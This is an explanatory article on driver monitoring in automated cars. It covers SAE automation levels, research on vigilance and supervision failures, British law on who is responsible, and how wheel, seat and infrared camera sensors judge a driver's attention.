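# Automated vehicles that refuse to operate unless the driver is attentive

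## What the design proposes and who is driving

Some cars that can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves check that the driver is attentive before they take over. A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to infer the driver's state from their hands, head or eyes, and if it finds no signs of attention, the automation stays off. This can happen even when the driver is attentive. For example, a driver watching the road on a motorway might press the button that hands over steering and speed. If her sunglasses stop a camera behind the steering wheel from detecting her eyes, the dashboard shows that the system is unavailable, and she keeps steering by hand.

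She was attentive and fit to do what the car needed, so this was a false refusal. But the designer can't simply allow sunglasses, because honest drivers and cheats wearing them look the same on camera. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman lists sunglasses among the tricks people use to defeat gaze tracking, along with holding phones above the steering wheel. Whether the car was right to be strict depends on what it needed her to do.

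### What the person must do at each level

The usual terms for driving automation come from SAE International, an engineering standards body, whose scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. The levels describe how the car and the person divide the work, not how well the car drives.

At Level 2, the car controls both speed and steering while a person supervises constantly. A car that follows its lane round a bend while keeping its distance from the car ahead is Level 2. The automation is not required to warn of trouble, and Koopman stresses that the supervisor has to notice the problem and step in. A car that also turns at junctions or stops at red lights is still Level 2, although the industry often calls it "Level 2+". People are poor at this kind of supervision, which is the main reason attention checks exist.

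At Level 3 the car does all of the driving, including watching the road, as long as it stays within its operating limits (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its maker designed the automation). The person may look away but must stay awake and in the seat, ready to resume driving when the car issues a takeover request. SAE calls this person a "fallback-ready user".

A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over within its limits. If a sensor fails or the car reaches those limits, it slows or stops by itself, which is called a minimum risk manoeuvre. Everyone aboard is a passenger. A Level 5 car can drive itself on any road and in any weather that a competent human could handle. No vehicle on the road in 2026 is Level 5.

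The scale depends on who has which duty, so two identical machines can be at different levels. Koopman argues that an advanced Level 2 car might be indistinguishable in practice from a driverless taxi and still count as Level 2, because its manufacturer says that a human supervisor is responsible. He describes the difference as "essentially in the mind of the manufacturer". Companies have a financial incentive to use this distinction. Many American state laws on automated vehicles apply only from Level 3 upwards, so a company can avoid them by naming a person as supervisor, which Koopman calls the Level 2 loophole. Tesla's taxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area, which keeps a safety driver in every car, may be an example. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, attributes this to Tesla's reluctance to give California's motor vehicle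 department the data that it requires for anything above Level 2.

### Three different cars

A fully automated vehicle (Level 4 or 5) performs the whole driving task and reaches a safe stop without human help. If a vehicle runs only when someone aboard is attentive because its driving would otherwise be unsafe, it depends on a person and belongs at Level 2 or 3, however it is marketed. If it can drive safely alone, the attentive person adds nothing to the driving, and the requirement needs some other justification.

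A maker may believe its car is Level 4 and still want a person in the seat as a backup until it has evidence that the software works, as companies do when they test. That person has the same job as a Level 2 supervisor and needs the same checks, because the maker's confidence in the software doesn't make the job any easier.

The puzzle goes away once it is clear which car people have in mind, and there are three candidates.

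The most common case is a supervised car sold under a self-driving name, such as Tesla's. The company still calls its system Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States, but renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany objected that the old name was misleading (Lambert 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). The attention check is essential in these cars because the driver is the only safeguard when the software errs, but a self-driving name undermines the check by suggesting that nobody needs to watch the road.

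A check also makes sense for a Level 3 car, which needs someone ready to take over. It should not require eyes on the road, because the car is meant to let its user look away. A person reading email may be fit to take over, but a person asleep is not. The check has to detect users who are asleep, out of the driver's seat or under the influence. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025), a review from Virginia Tech, collects studies in which users of such systems did these things.

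The last candidate is a Level 4 car designed to wait until its passengers do something, such as fasten their seat belts or tap a screen to agree to the trip. Neither action shows that they are paying attention to the road, and a passenger could meet the requirement and then fall asleep.

### Refusing to engage, refusing to move and shutting off

The woman in sunglasses encountered the mildest and most common form of the design, a refusal to engage. The automation stayed off, but she could still drive. She lost some comfort, but she probably paid more attention than she would have with the system on, because she had to steer. The conditions that must be met before the automation engages are called the engagement gate, and attention is only one of them. Koopman also wants the automation to refuse on the wrong type of road or in the wrong weather, because ordinary drivers cannot judge how faded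 a lane marking can be before a camera can no longer detect it.

Refusing to move at all is harsher than leaving the automation off. The alcohol interlock, which many courts order for people convicted of drink-driving, is a long-established version that keeps the engine from starting until the driver gives a clean breath sample. An attention interlock could strand an alert driver because of glare on a camera lens, perhaps at night or on the way to a hospital, so a designer would need far stronger evidence to justify it.

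A car without a steering wheel cannot move if its automation will not engage, because nobody can drive it by hand. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat car with no wheel or pedals, can already be prevented from driving for reasons unrelated to attention. It cannot operate without a paid monthly subscription (Herger, 2026, *Tesla Opens Orders for Cybercab*), and its sales agreements allow Tesla to disable a car remotely if the owner sells it without permission (Muller, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab*).

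Shutting the automation off mid-drive is more dangerous than refusing to start it. At 110 km/h a car covers about 300 metres in ten seconds, and Koopman estimates that a mentally absent supervisor may need tens of seconds to grasp the situation again. If the software cuts out as soon as the camera loses the driver's eyes, the steering goes back to someone who is probably not ready to take it. Koopman prefers that the car alert the driver, drive more cautiously during the alert, and stop somewhere sensible if nobody reacts. A designer can therefore set strict conditions for starting the automation but has to withdraw it gradually, which is a good reason to treat the two decisions separately even though the same camera may feed both.

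### What is on the road at the end of 2026

Level 2 systems are common. Hua and colleagues cite global sales of 11.2 million cars with such systems in 2020, and about 2 million in 2023 with the newer kind that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. General Motors, Ford, BMW, Hyundai and others offer hands-free versions, and the feature is reaching cheaper vehicles. Ford plans to offer one on an electric pickup costing $28,350, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, reports that Tesla's supervised system had approval in nine EU countries and more than 100,000 customers there by the company's third-quarter filing.

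More systems at the same level are planned. Mercedes-Benz has announced hands-free motorway driving at up to 130 km/h for Germany at the end of 2026 and for the United States during 2027. Ashby (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* that, according to the company, drivers must always be ready to take over. The same wording would fit a Level 3 car, so a buyer can't tell from it whether the driver may stop watching the road. With an assistance system like this one, the driver may not. Toyota plans a "Level 2++" system from 2028 that allows hands-free driving on ordinary roads, according to News On Japan's *Toyota Targets Autonomous Driving From 2028*.

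Level 3 is rare. In August 2025 Hua and colleagues counted three makers that had brought it to market: Honda in Japan from 2021, Mercedes-Benz in Germany from 2022 and later in parts of the United States, and BMW in Germany from 2024. The American version of the Mercedes system was approved only in California and Nevada, came only on the S-Class and EQS, and worked in conditions such as heavy motorway traffic at up to 40 mph. As of December 2026 the three systems may no longer all be on sale, since the count is more than a year old and recent news is mostly about cars that have yet to arrive. Volkswagen has a Level 3 test permit in the Chinese city of Hefei and hopes to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert (2026), *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors will introduce its "eyes-off" system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and plans a wider rollout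 later, but has given no date for it (Walford (2026), *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

Level 4 vehicles operate mainly as taxis, and robotaxi fleets are growing on three continents. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, operates commercially in eight American states, and Baidu's Apollo Go had covered more than 130 million driverless kilometres in China by early 2025. A fully driverless service has just opened on the Las Vegas Strip. Tesla runs a smaller service in Texas and Florida, and its Cybercab has carried paying passengers in Austin since 3 September.

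In March 2026, Newsday reported that no one in the United States could buy a fully automated car. By December, it was almost possible. In mid-November Tesla invited selected customers to order a Cybercab for $29,990 plus $299 a month, with deliveries to begin in Austin in December (Potter, *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*). The car drives only inside Tesla's taxi zones, which cover parts of eight cities and may change. Tesla described the first private deliveries as a small pilot, and in October every Cybercab it built was still going into its own fleet, according to Potter's *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*. On 3 December Musk told shareholders that the company was "a little bit slow on selling Cybercab" because the car has no controls. No private delivery was known by then.

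A second candidate, from the company Tensor, keeps its steering wheel. Tensor has shown a Level 4 car for private owners, with 37 cameras and five lidars (laser scanners), and promised deliveries in 2026. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Tensor показала личный автомобиль с автопилотом четвёртого уровня*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, that the owner can take over the driving or summon the empty car. In such a car, a check on the person would make most sense when control passes from the car to the person, who may have been asleep a minute earlier.

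Tesla's plan for the cars it has already sold mixes the categories further. It now aims to let owners' cars drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside its taxi zones and as part of its managed taxi fleet. The same car would then be a Level 4 taxi on one street and a Level 2 car needing constant supervision a few streets away. Its attention check would have to change with the level, and so would its owner's habits, which may be harder to change.

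### The bodies and rules that recur

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal vehicle safety standards and can force recalls. It has opened an inquiry into Tesla's certification that the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, meets all of those standards. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and issues recommendations that it cannot enforce. Its cases include two 2024 crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars with the hands-free BlueCruise system struck stopped vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, rates cars for safety, including how well partial automation guards against an inattentive driver. Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme that gives cars star ratings, also grades assisted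 driving.

Two United Nations regulations matter for countries that apply the UN's vehicle rules, which the United States does not. Regulation 171 covers driver assistance at Level 2. Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping at Level 3. It first capped the speed at 60 km/h but now permits lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h. Neither regulation covers driverless cars, and in 2025 the UN's vehicle-rules body was still drafting a broader regulation for Level 3 and above.

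## Deciding what the person is needed for

Checking a driver's attention improves safety only if an attentive driver can make the car safer. Before choosing a camera or an alert, a designer should therefore list the failures the driver is there to catch and ask whether an ordinary driver could catch them. In a supervised car, these failures come without warning, sometimes after months without a problem. Psychologists have studied people in similar jobs since the 1940s, and most of their findings suggest that people are poor at catching such failures.

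### What happens to people who watch machines

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he devised. A pointer like a clock hand moved in regular steps on a plain white background and occasionally made a double jump. Observers watched for two hours and reported each double jump they saw. Their detection rate fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour, then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this pattern the vigilance decrement.

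Mackworth also looked for remedies. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decrement. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that relying mainly on a line in a car's manual telling the driver to stay alert may not work well.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, the usual framework, separates a watcher's sensitivity from her criterion, the amount of evidence she needs before reporting a signal. Her sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of real signals she reports, F is the share of non-signals she reports by mistake, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A watcher who reports 84% of signals and 16% of non-signals has a d′ of about 2. If she becomes more reluctant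 to report, she might report 69% of signals and 7% of non-signals, and her d′ would still be about 2. Some early experiments found this kind of shift in criterion, and others found a real loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate add that watchers may stop attending for stretches.

The dispute matters for cars because a camera can detect a driver who has looked away, but it will struggle to detect one who is watching the road but has become slow to believe the car is making a mistake.

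Driving differs from watching a clock. Hemmerich and colleagues contrast an empty motorway, where a driver rarely has to respond, with rush-hour city traffic, which demands constant processing. The vigilance findings apply best to the motorway, which is also where most hands-free systems work. However, several classic experiments presented about 30 signals an hour, far more often than a good driving system fails.

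In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about process plants and aircraft, where designers automated what they could and left the operator with the rest. One remaining task was watching for rare faults, which she called "humanly impossible" because nobody can maintain effective visual attention for much more than half an hour when little happens. Plants tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Likewise, a driver can rest a hand on the steering wheel without paying attention to the road.

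Bainbridge also pointed out that plants install automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. The operator's skills fade from lack of use, yet operators usually take over when something is wrong and the task is harder than normal. She advised shutting a process down automatically wherever that is simple and cheap. If a failure unfolds within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

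Applied strictly, her rule would forbid carmakers from relying on a supervisor to handle any failure that leaves only a few seconds to respond. That may be too strict for roads, since drivers do cope with sudden hazards, but those drivers are already steering, and the evidence suggests that this helps a great deal. *Requirements for Monitoring Inattention of the Responsible Human in an Autonomous Vehicle* (DiMatteo, Berry and Czarnecki, 2020) describes an experiment by Saxby and colleagues with 168 people in a driving simulator. One group tired themselves by driving for half an hour on a curved road in gusting wind, while the other spent the half hour supervising a car that drove itself. Everyone then drove manually for four minutes, knowing that an emergency was coming, and the supervisors crashed more often than the tired drivers.

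Fatigue may not be the whole explanation, because other researchers have seen performance fall after only a few minutes of supervision. DiMatteo and colleagues cite a theory that attention shrinks to fit the demands of the task. According to this theory, people do not look harder for hazards when the car takes over the steering.

In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a more recent simulator study, drivers also made their first useful manoeuvre later with hands-free automation than when they drove themselves, and they came closer to a collision. Carsten, Perrier and Jamson (2023) reviewed evidence from real roads for the British transport ministry in *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*. Their findings on attention agree with those from simulators: drivers look at the road less at Level 2 even with their hands on the wheel, and less still with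 their hands off. Most of the hands-free data came from North America, and the reviewers doubt that it applies fully to British drivers, who are less inclined to do other things at the wheel.

Better automation makes drivers less ready to intervene. Koopman gives the example of a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs and drives through the next one. A driver whose car missed half the signs would be ready to brake at every one, but nobody is still ready after 999 correct stops.

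Some invented numbers show how this can cancel an improvement. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 km and its supervisor misses one error in a hundred, which gives one crash every 100,000 km. The maker then cuts errors to one every 10,000 km, but the supervisor relaxes and misses one in five. The crash rate doubles, to one every 50,000 km. Better automation reduces crashes only if the share of errors people miss grows by a smaller factor than the error rate falls. Eventually errors become so rare that the car is safe whatever the supervisor does, but reaching that point can take years on the road.

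### Drivers who crashed while looking at the object

Making drivers keep their eyes on the road is not enough to solve these problems, as Victor and colleagues (2018) showed in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. They ran three experiments with 106 drivers on a test track, and the most relevant results come from 76 of them. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the set-up for those 76 in detail.

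Each driver sat at the wheel of a Volvo that appeared to drive itself, with a safety driver in the back seat. For 30 minutes it followed another car at up to 70 km/h on a rural track near Gothenburg. The researchers had told the drivers to supervise continuously because the automation might not handle everything, such as objects in the lane. Drivers who looked away too long or too often received a reminder. Then the car in front swerved aside to reveal either a garbage bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres ahead. The drivers had roughly three seconds to react, and the automation neither braked nor warned them.

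The reminders kept people watching the road, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object with their eyes on it. The 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed about as often as the rest.

Afterwards, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. Pipkorn and colleagues timed when each driver first showed surprise, gripped the wheel, steered and braked. Drivers who crashed were generally later at every step, and some hit the object without touching the wheel.

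The study had only 76 drivers, so the true crash rate in these conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. People on a test track with researchers in the back seat may also assume that nobody will let them get hurt. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, but they gave their ratings after the event, so the crash may have influenced their answers. Pipkorn and colleagues reanalysed data from the same 76 drivers, which adds detail but is not an independent replication.

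Even so, the experiment shows that signs of attentiveness do not prove a driver is ready to act. To avoid the bag, a driver had to see it, realise that the car would not avoid it, and then steer or brake. Gaze tracking gives evidence about the first step, and a hand on the wheel shortens the last by a fraction of a second, but neither shows what the driver expects the car to do.

Attention checks are still worth having. Pipkorn and colleagues report that Tivesten and colleagues found warning signs in drivers' behaviour during the half hour before the conflict. Seventy per cent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead. Staring too fixedly at the road centre and responding slowly to reminders also predicted a crash. A missing sign of attention is therefore good evidence that a driver is not ready, but a normal one is only weak evidence that she is.

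Victor and colleagues concluded that makers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is still in charge. One way to try to make that clear is to keep the driver physically involved. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of steering in a simulator with 24 drivers. In one, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel continuously. In the other, control switched to the driver when she pushed hard enough and returned to the automation after she let go. Drivers felt that the car understood them less when its steering force opposed theirs, and they valued gentle guidance that matched what they were trying to do.

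This supports designs in which intervening takes little effort, but it doesn't resolve the harder problem of complacency. The researchers had warned people that the automation might fail, and it failed in every automated trial. With a failure every two minutes, drivers had no chance to become complacent.

Level 3 removes the duty to watch the road, though people may not give up the habit at once. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026), eight Dutch driving assessors rode through real traffic jams in a car that seemed to drive itself. They were free to look away but mostly kept monitoring the traffic. Experts' behaviour on a short first ride is weak evidence of how commuters will behave after a year with the system, so it would be unwise to count on such vigilance in a safety argument.

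### Whether anyone can owe a duty to watch

If people are such poor watchers, it may be unfair to blame them for failing to watch. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin (2014) consider a car that can drive itself and crashes less often than the average driver. They ask whether the state may still require the user to watch the road and intervene, and hold her liable when she fails.

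They first grant that the duty could be justified. If such cars cut accidents by 15% and an attentive user cut deaths by another 15%, users would seem to have a moral obligation to stay alert, at least for dangers a person could reasonably foresee and react to. The duty would also let the technology develop gradually. The justification therefore depends on whether users who stay alert can prevent accidents.

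They doubt that it would. German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million km in the years they cite. A safer automated car might have one every two million. Someone who travels 15,000 km a year would go more than 130 years before having one, and would have to be alert when it happened. People might also take the wheel when nothing was wrong and cause a crash that the car would have avoided.

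Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that if people typically cannot intervene in time, punishing them is a kind of defamation. By convicting someone, the state publicly declares that her carelessness killed a person, and it should not do this when she never had a real chance to prevent the death. They instead favour sharing the cost of accidents among all users of such cars, through a tax or compulsory insurance, without blaming anyone for inattention.

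The duty also prevents the car from doing most of what would make it useful. Its owner could not send it off to park, sleep on the way home or ride in it drunk, and disabled and elderly people who cannot drive could not use it at all. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin list these losses but treat several as morally secondary. Excluding blind or frail passengers seems more serious than that, since their alternative is often not travelling.

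The strength of this objection depends on the car's level of automation. Requiring attention at Level 2 takes nothing away from a blind passenger, because a car that needs a supervisor could never carry her safely on her own. A Level 4 car could, so there the requirement takes away the whole benefit. A strict requirement can even cause deaths at Level 4, because a drunk owner whose car refuses to drive him home may decide to drive it himself if it has a steering wheel.

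Defenders of the duty can reply that a person might still catch a rare failure, and that saving one life is worth some boredom. The evidence from Gothenburg gives this reply some support, since 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the object with no help from the car (Ljung Aust 2020, *How do we know the driver is in the loop*). A human backup that catches seven failures in ten would be valuable.

However, that object was in plain view, and it appeared after half an hour of driving with reminders to look ahead. The remaining failures in a Level 4 car come after months of faultless trips, which no test track can reproduce. Even a professional supervisor may not be watching the road. When an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in March 2018, its supervisor was looking down just before the impact, according to the preliminary investigation that DiMatteo and colleagues cite.

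Needless interventions by attentive passengers could cancel out the crashes they prevent. At one crash per two million km, a fleet has 500 crashes in a billion kilometres. If watchful passengers prevent a fifth of them, that is 100 fewer crashes. But if the same passengers also grab the wheel needlessly once every 10,000 km, they intervene 100,000 times, and if one in a thousand of those interventions causes a crash, they cause roughly 100 crashes. The intervention figures are guesses, but a maker who wants an attentive person in a car this safe should have to measure them.

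The type of failure matters as much as its frequency. Koopman distinguishes limitations, which a driver can understand and prepare for, from misbehaviour, such as a sudden swerve that no ordinary person could correct. He regards misbehaviour as a design defect. A car that never tries to stop at traffic lights is easier to supervise than one that stops at nearly all of them. If a failure is slow or predictable enough for a person to handle, the car can often detect it too, and then a takeover request will be more useful than having the driver watch constantly.

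Some specialists draw the same conclusion. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts from universities and industry what an automated car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. A British user experience researcher argued that designers should build in effective fallbacks because users' attention may lapse, and a Dutch traffic psychologist thought the car should not depend on continuous alertness. A third expert wanted clear and timely takeover warnings, which assumes that a person will sometimes be there to respond. The interviews were not about fallback, so they do not show a consensus.

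### How British law assigns the role

Under British law, the person supervising a Level 2 car is its driver. Carsten and colleagues explain that the driver must keep proper control at all times and should, under the Highway Code, use any assistance system as its manufacturer instructs. A court may treat a breach of the Code as evidence against the driver. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles (2026)* describes the resulting disparity, in which drivers are held responsible for failures of a system they may not fully understand.

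The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government planned to bring fully into force in the second half of 2027, creates different roles for cars that drive themselves. Ministers may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally while nobody monitors it or its surroundings in case they need to step in immediately. A supervised car fails this test, so the person behind the wheel remains an ordinary driver.

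Some authorised features need a "user-in-charge", someone sitting where she could control the car. While the feature is on, she is not liable for offences arising from how the car drives, such as speeding, but she keeps a driver's other duties, such as insurance. If the car issues a takeover request, she becomes responsible again when the time it allows runs out. Other features are "no-user-in-charge", which means that everyone aboard is a passenger and a licensed operator oversees the journey. In both cases a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the car drives.

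These categories do not match the SAE levels exactly. A Level 4 motorway feature that can stop safely by itself may still have a user-in-charge, because someone has to drive after the exit. The Act meets Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's main concern, since it does not punish a person for failing to watch a car she was entitled to ignore. Their objection could still apply when a takeover request expires, if the car has not given her enough time to take over.

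### Matching the check to the role

The table gives the check that suits each role. Test drivers count as supervisors.

| Role | Where it arises | What the car needs from the person | What a check should establish | What it should not demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Level 2; in British law, the driver | To notice an error without any warning and correct it | That she is awake, sober and watching the road, can steer at once, and understands that the car may not react to a hazard | Proof of attention from a single signal, such as a hand on the wheel |
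| Fallback | Level 3, and Level 4 features that hand back control; in British law, the user-in-charge | To resume driving after a takeover request | That she is in the driver's seat, awake, fit to drive and able to notice the request | Eyes on the road |
| Passenger | Level 4 or 5 with no one in charge | Nothing for the driving itself | That seat belts are fastened and the doors are closed; if she asks to drive, that she is fit and ready to take control | Attention, sobriety or a driving licence |

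## Measuring attention

To apply the checks in the table above, a car has to establish that someone is awake, sober, in the driver's seat or watching the road. A sensor can detect a body in a seat fairly directly, but software has to infer the driver's mental state from the force on the steering wheel, the angle of the head or the gap between the eyelids.

In *General Safety Regulation*, a study for the European Commission, Huysamen, Collins and Wardle (2021) proposed that a Level 3 or 4 car should monitor whether the driver is present, awake, attentive, busy with something else or suddenly ill. They concluded that the technology of the time could not continuously and reliably measure drowsiness, mental attention or non-driving activities. The technology has since improved, and Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) now gives carmakers credit for detecting drowsiness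 and phone use. But none of the sensors described here measures mental attention.

### Sensors in the wheel, the seat and the cabin

The oldest check uses a torque sensor in the steering column, which measures how hard the driver twists the wheel. Resting hands pull slightly on the rim and make small corrections, so the software treats a little force as a hand on the wheel. A careful driver on a straight road may hold the wheel without twisting it and get an unnecessary attention reminder. A weight fixed to the rim can also register as a hand. The IIHS now tests cars with such weights when it rates them, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026).

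Before a Tesla crashed at Williston, Florida, its automation had been on for 37 minutes, and the torque sensor had registered the driver's hands for 25 seconds of that time. In a more recent study of everyday driving, drivers using hands-on systems received a hands-off reminder every 3.2 miles (5 km) on average. Some had probably let go and others may have been holding the wheel too lightly, but torque data alone cannot distinguish the two.

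A touch-sensitive wheel has an electrode under its covering. A hand changes the electrical capacitance of the rim, so the sensor can detect contact even if the driver isn't turning the wheel. If the rim is divided into zones, the sensor can also detect whether one or both hands are on it. Gloves weaken the signal, and some objects can produce a signal like that of skin. Euro NCAP lists cold, dry, calloused and wet fingers as conditions that can stop dashboard touch controls from working, and a steering wheel that uses the same kind of sensing may have the same problem.

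Whichever sensor a maker chooses, it establishes only that a hand is there, which made little difference in the Gothenburg experiment.

A pressure sensor in the seat cushion detects weight, and a switch in the buckle detects a fastened belt. A heavy bag can trigger the pressure sensor, and a belt can be fastened with nobody in it. In one of the Ford crashes described below, the recorder in a stationary Hyundai registered the driver's belt as latched, yet photographs suggest that the belt lay across an empty seat. The driver was getting out when the Ford hit his car. A sleeping person wearing a belt triggers both sensors, so they can rule out an empty seat but little else.

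Many cars also estimate drowsiness from steering, because tired drivers drift and then correct. Ford's version measures variability in steering, so it does not work when the automation is steering, which is when drowsiness becomes harder to notice. The camera in the Mustang Mach-E cars that crashed in 2024 could not compensate for this, because Ford had designed it to detect distraction, not drowsiness or impairment.

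Alcohol impairment is the only kind of unfitness to drive that a sensor can measure chemically. An interlock does this well, but the driver has to blow into it. Engineers have been developing passive sensors that estimate alcohol from the air near the driver's mouth or from light reflected by a fingertip. These require no action from the driver, although a drunk passenger could contaminate an air sample. The NTSB has again urged NHTSA to require passive alcohol sensors, driver monitoring or both in all new vehicles, and wants these systems to prevent or limit driving when they detect impairment. Congress had already set NHTSA a deadline for a rule on impaired-driving technology, which the agency missed.

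Researchers also measure heart rate, breathing and skin conductance, which change with fatigue and workload. However, few people would wear a chest strap to drive to work. The signals are also ambiguous, since an alert driver and an angry one may both have a racing heart.

### From an infrared image to a label

Most driver monitoring systems now rely on a small camera that faces the driver from the steering column, the dashboard or a windscreen pillar. Lamps beside it shine near-infrared light on her face, which she cannot see, so they can stay on all night without dazzling her. A filter over the lens blocks most visible light and reduces the effect of passing headlights.

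The software finds the face in each frame and marks landmarks on it, such as the corners of the eyes, the edges of the lids and the tip of the nose. The spacing of these points changes predictably as the head turns, so the software can fit a three-dimensional model of a face to them and calculate the head's yaw (turn to the left or right), pitch (tilt up or down) and roll (tilt towards a shoulder).

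Head pose gives only a rough idea of where someone is looking, so the software also measures the eyes. The pupil stands out in infrared, and the lamps leave small bright reflections on the cornea. When the eye turns, the pupil moves relative to those reflections. From this offset and the position of the head, the software calculates the driver's line of sight and what it meets. Ford divides the driver's surroundings into zones, including the windscreen, the instrument cluster, the central screen, the side windows and the footwells, and counts drivers as attentive only when they look at the windscreen.

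Eyelid opening is a separate signal. Euro NCAP defines it as the gap between the lids, measured through the middle of the eye while the driver is awake and attentive, and requires systems to work for openings from 6 to 12 millimetres. One driver's eyes may therefore be open no wider when alert than another's are when half closed. A single limit for everyone would mislabel some people as sleepy on every trip, so the software needs a baseline for each driver.

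Finally, timers and counters turn a series of frames into a label of attentive or inattentive. A single frame is weak evidence, because even attentive drivers blink and check their mirrors. Ford's software also gives the label a confidence score on a five-point scale.

If the software misplaces the corner of an eye by a few pixels, its estimates of both head pose and gaze direction shift. The NTSB gives the Ford camera's maximum gaze error as 4.1 degrees, or about 6.6 cm on a surface 91 cm from the driver's eyes. That is accurate enough to distinguish the windscreen from the central screen. On the road 60 metres ahead, however, the same error is about 4.3 metres, more than the width of a lane. A camera this accurate can show that a driver is looking through the windscreen, but not whether she is looking at the stopped car ahead or the empty lane beside it.

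### Owls, lizards and thresholds

Euro NCAP distinguishes between "owl" and "lizard" movements when a driver looks away from the road. In an owl movement, the head turns and the eyes follow, as when a driver looks out of a side window. In a lizard movement, the eyes move while the face stays forward, as when a driver reads a phone on her knee. Head pose is usually enough to detect an owl movement, but detecting a lizard movement requires eye tracking. Cars also have to recognise when a driver leans her whole body, for example towards the passenger footwell.

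The 2026 protocol sets the following thresholds. The distances are for a car travelling at 110 km/h.

| State | Definition | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | One gaze away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds | 92 to 122 m |
| Short distraction | Repeated glances away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 | At least 306 m |
| Drowsiness | A level above 7 on the Karolinska scale, or an equivalent | Not applicable |
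| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds | 31 to 61 m |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more | 92 m or more |
| Unresponsive | No look at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning, or eyes closed for 6 seconds or more | 183 m or more with eyes closed |

These definitions are for a consumer rating, and makers may use other methods to detect short distraction or drowsiness. A long look at a mirror also counts as distraction, because a driver who stares into it for three seconds cannot react to the car ahead. Under the protocol, however, makers may treat driving-related glances differently when they add up short glances.

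The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale is a questionnaire on which people rate their own sleepiness from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). A rating of 8 means they are sleepy and need some effort to stay awake. Cameras cannot record this feeling, so software estimates it from signs such as slow blinks, and engineers compare the estimates with drivers' own ratings. The measure can therefore be no more accurate than drivers' knowledge of their own sleepiness, and Huysamen and colleagues found evidence that automated driving impairs this knowledge.

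Monitoring systems also need time at the start of a trip. Euro NCAP allows a system one minute of driving before it begins to monitor, and up to ten minutes at 50 km/h or more to learn what it needs to detect impairment, including drowsiness. A driver who lives near a motorway could try to turn on the automation before the car can usefully estimate how tired she is.

Attention is also harder to measure at Level 3, because the user may look wherever she likes. Huysamen and colleagues point out that a camera may not record her eyes when she looks down at a book. A reader's lowered eyelids also look much like a sleeper's. Designers can add cameras, restrict where the user may hold her book, or occasionally prompt her to respond.

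### Sunglasses, masks, darkness and skin

The woman in sunglasses whose car refused to engage might have been able to use the system with a different pair. Whether sunglasses interfere with the camera depends on how much light the lenses let through at the camera's wavelength, and some lenses that look dark to people are almost clear in infrared. Euro NCAP requires systems to work through glasses that transmit more than 70% of that light. If the lenses transmit less than 15%, the system is allowed to stop working, provided that it tells the driver within ten seconds.

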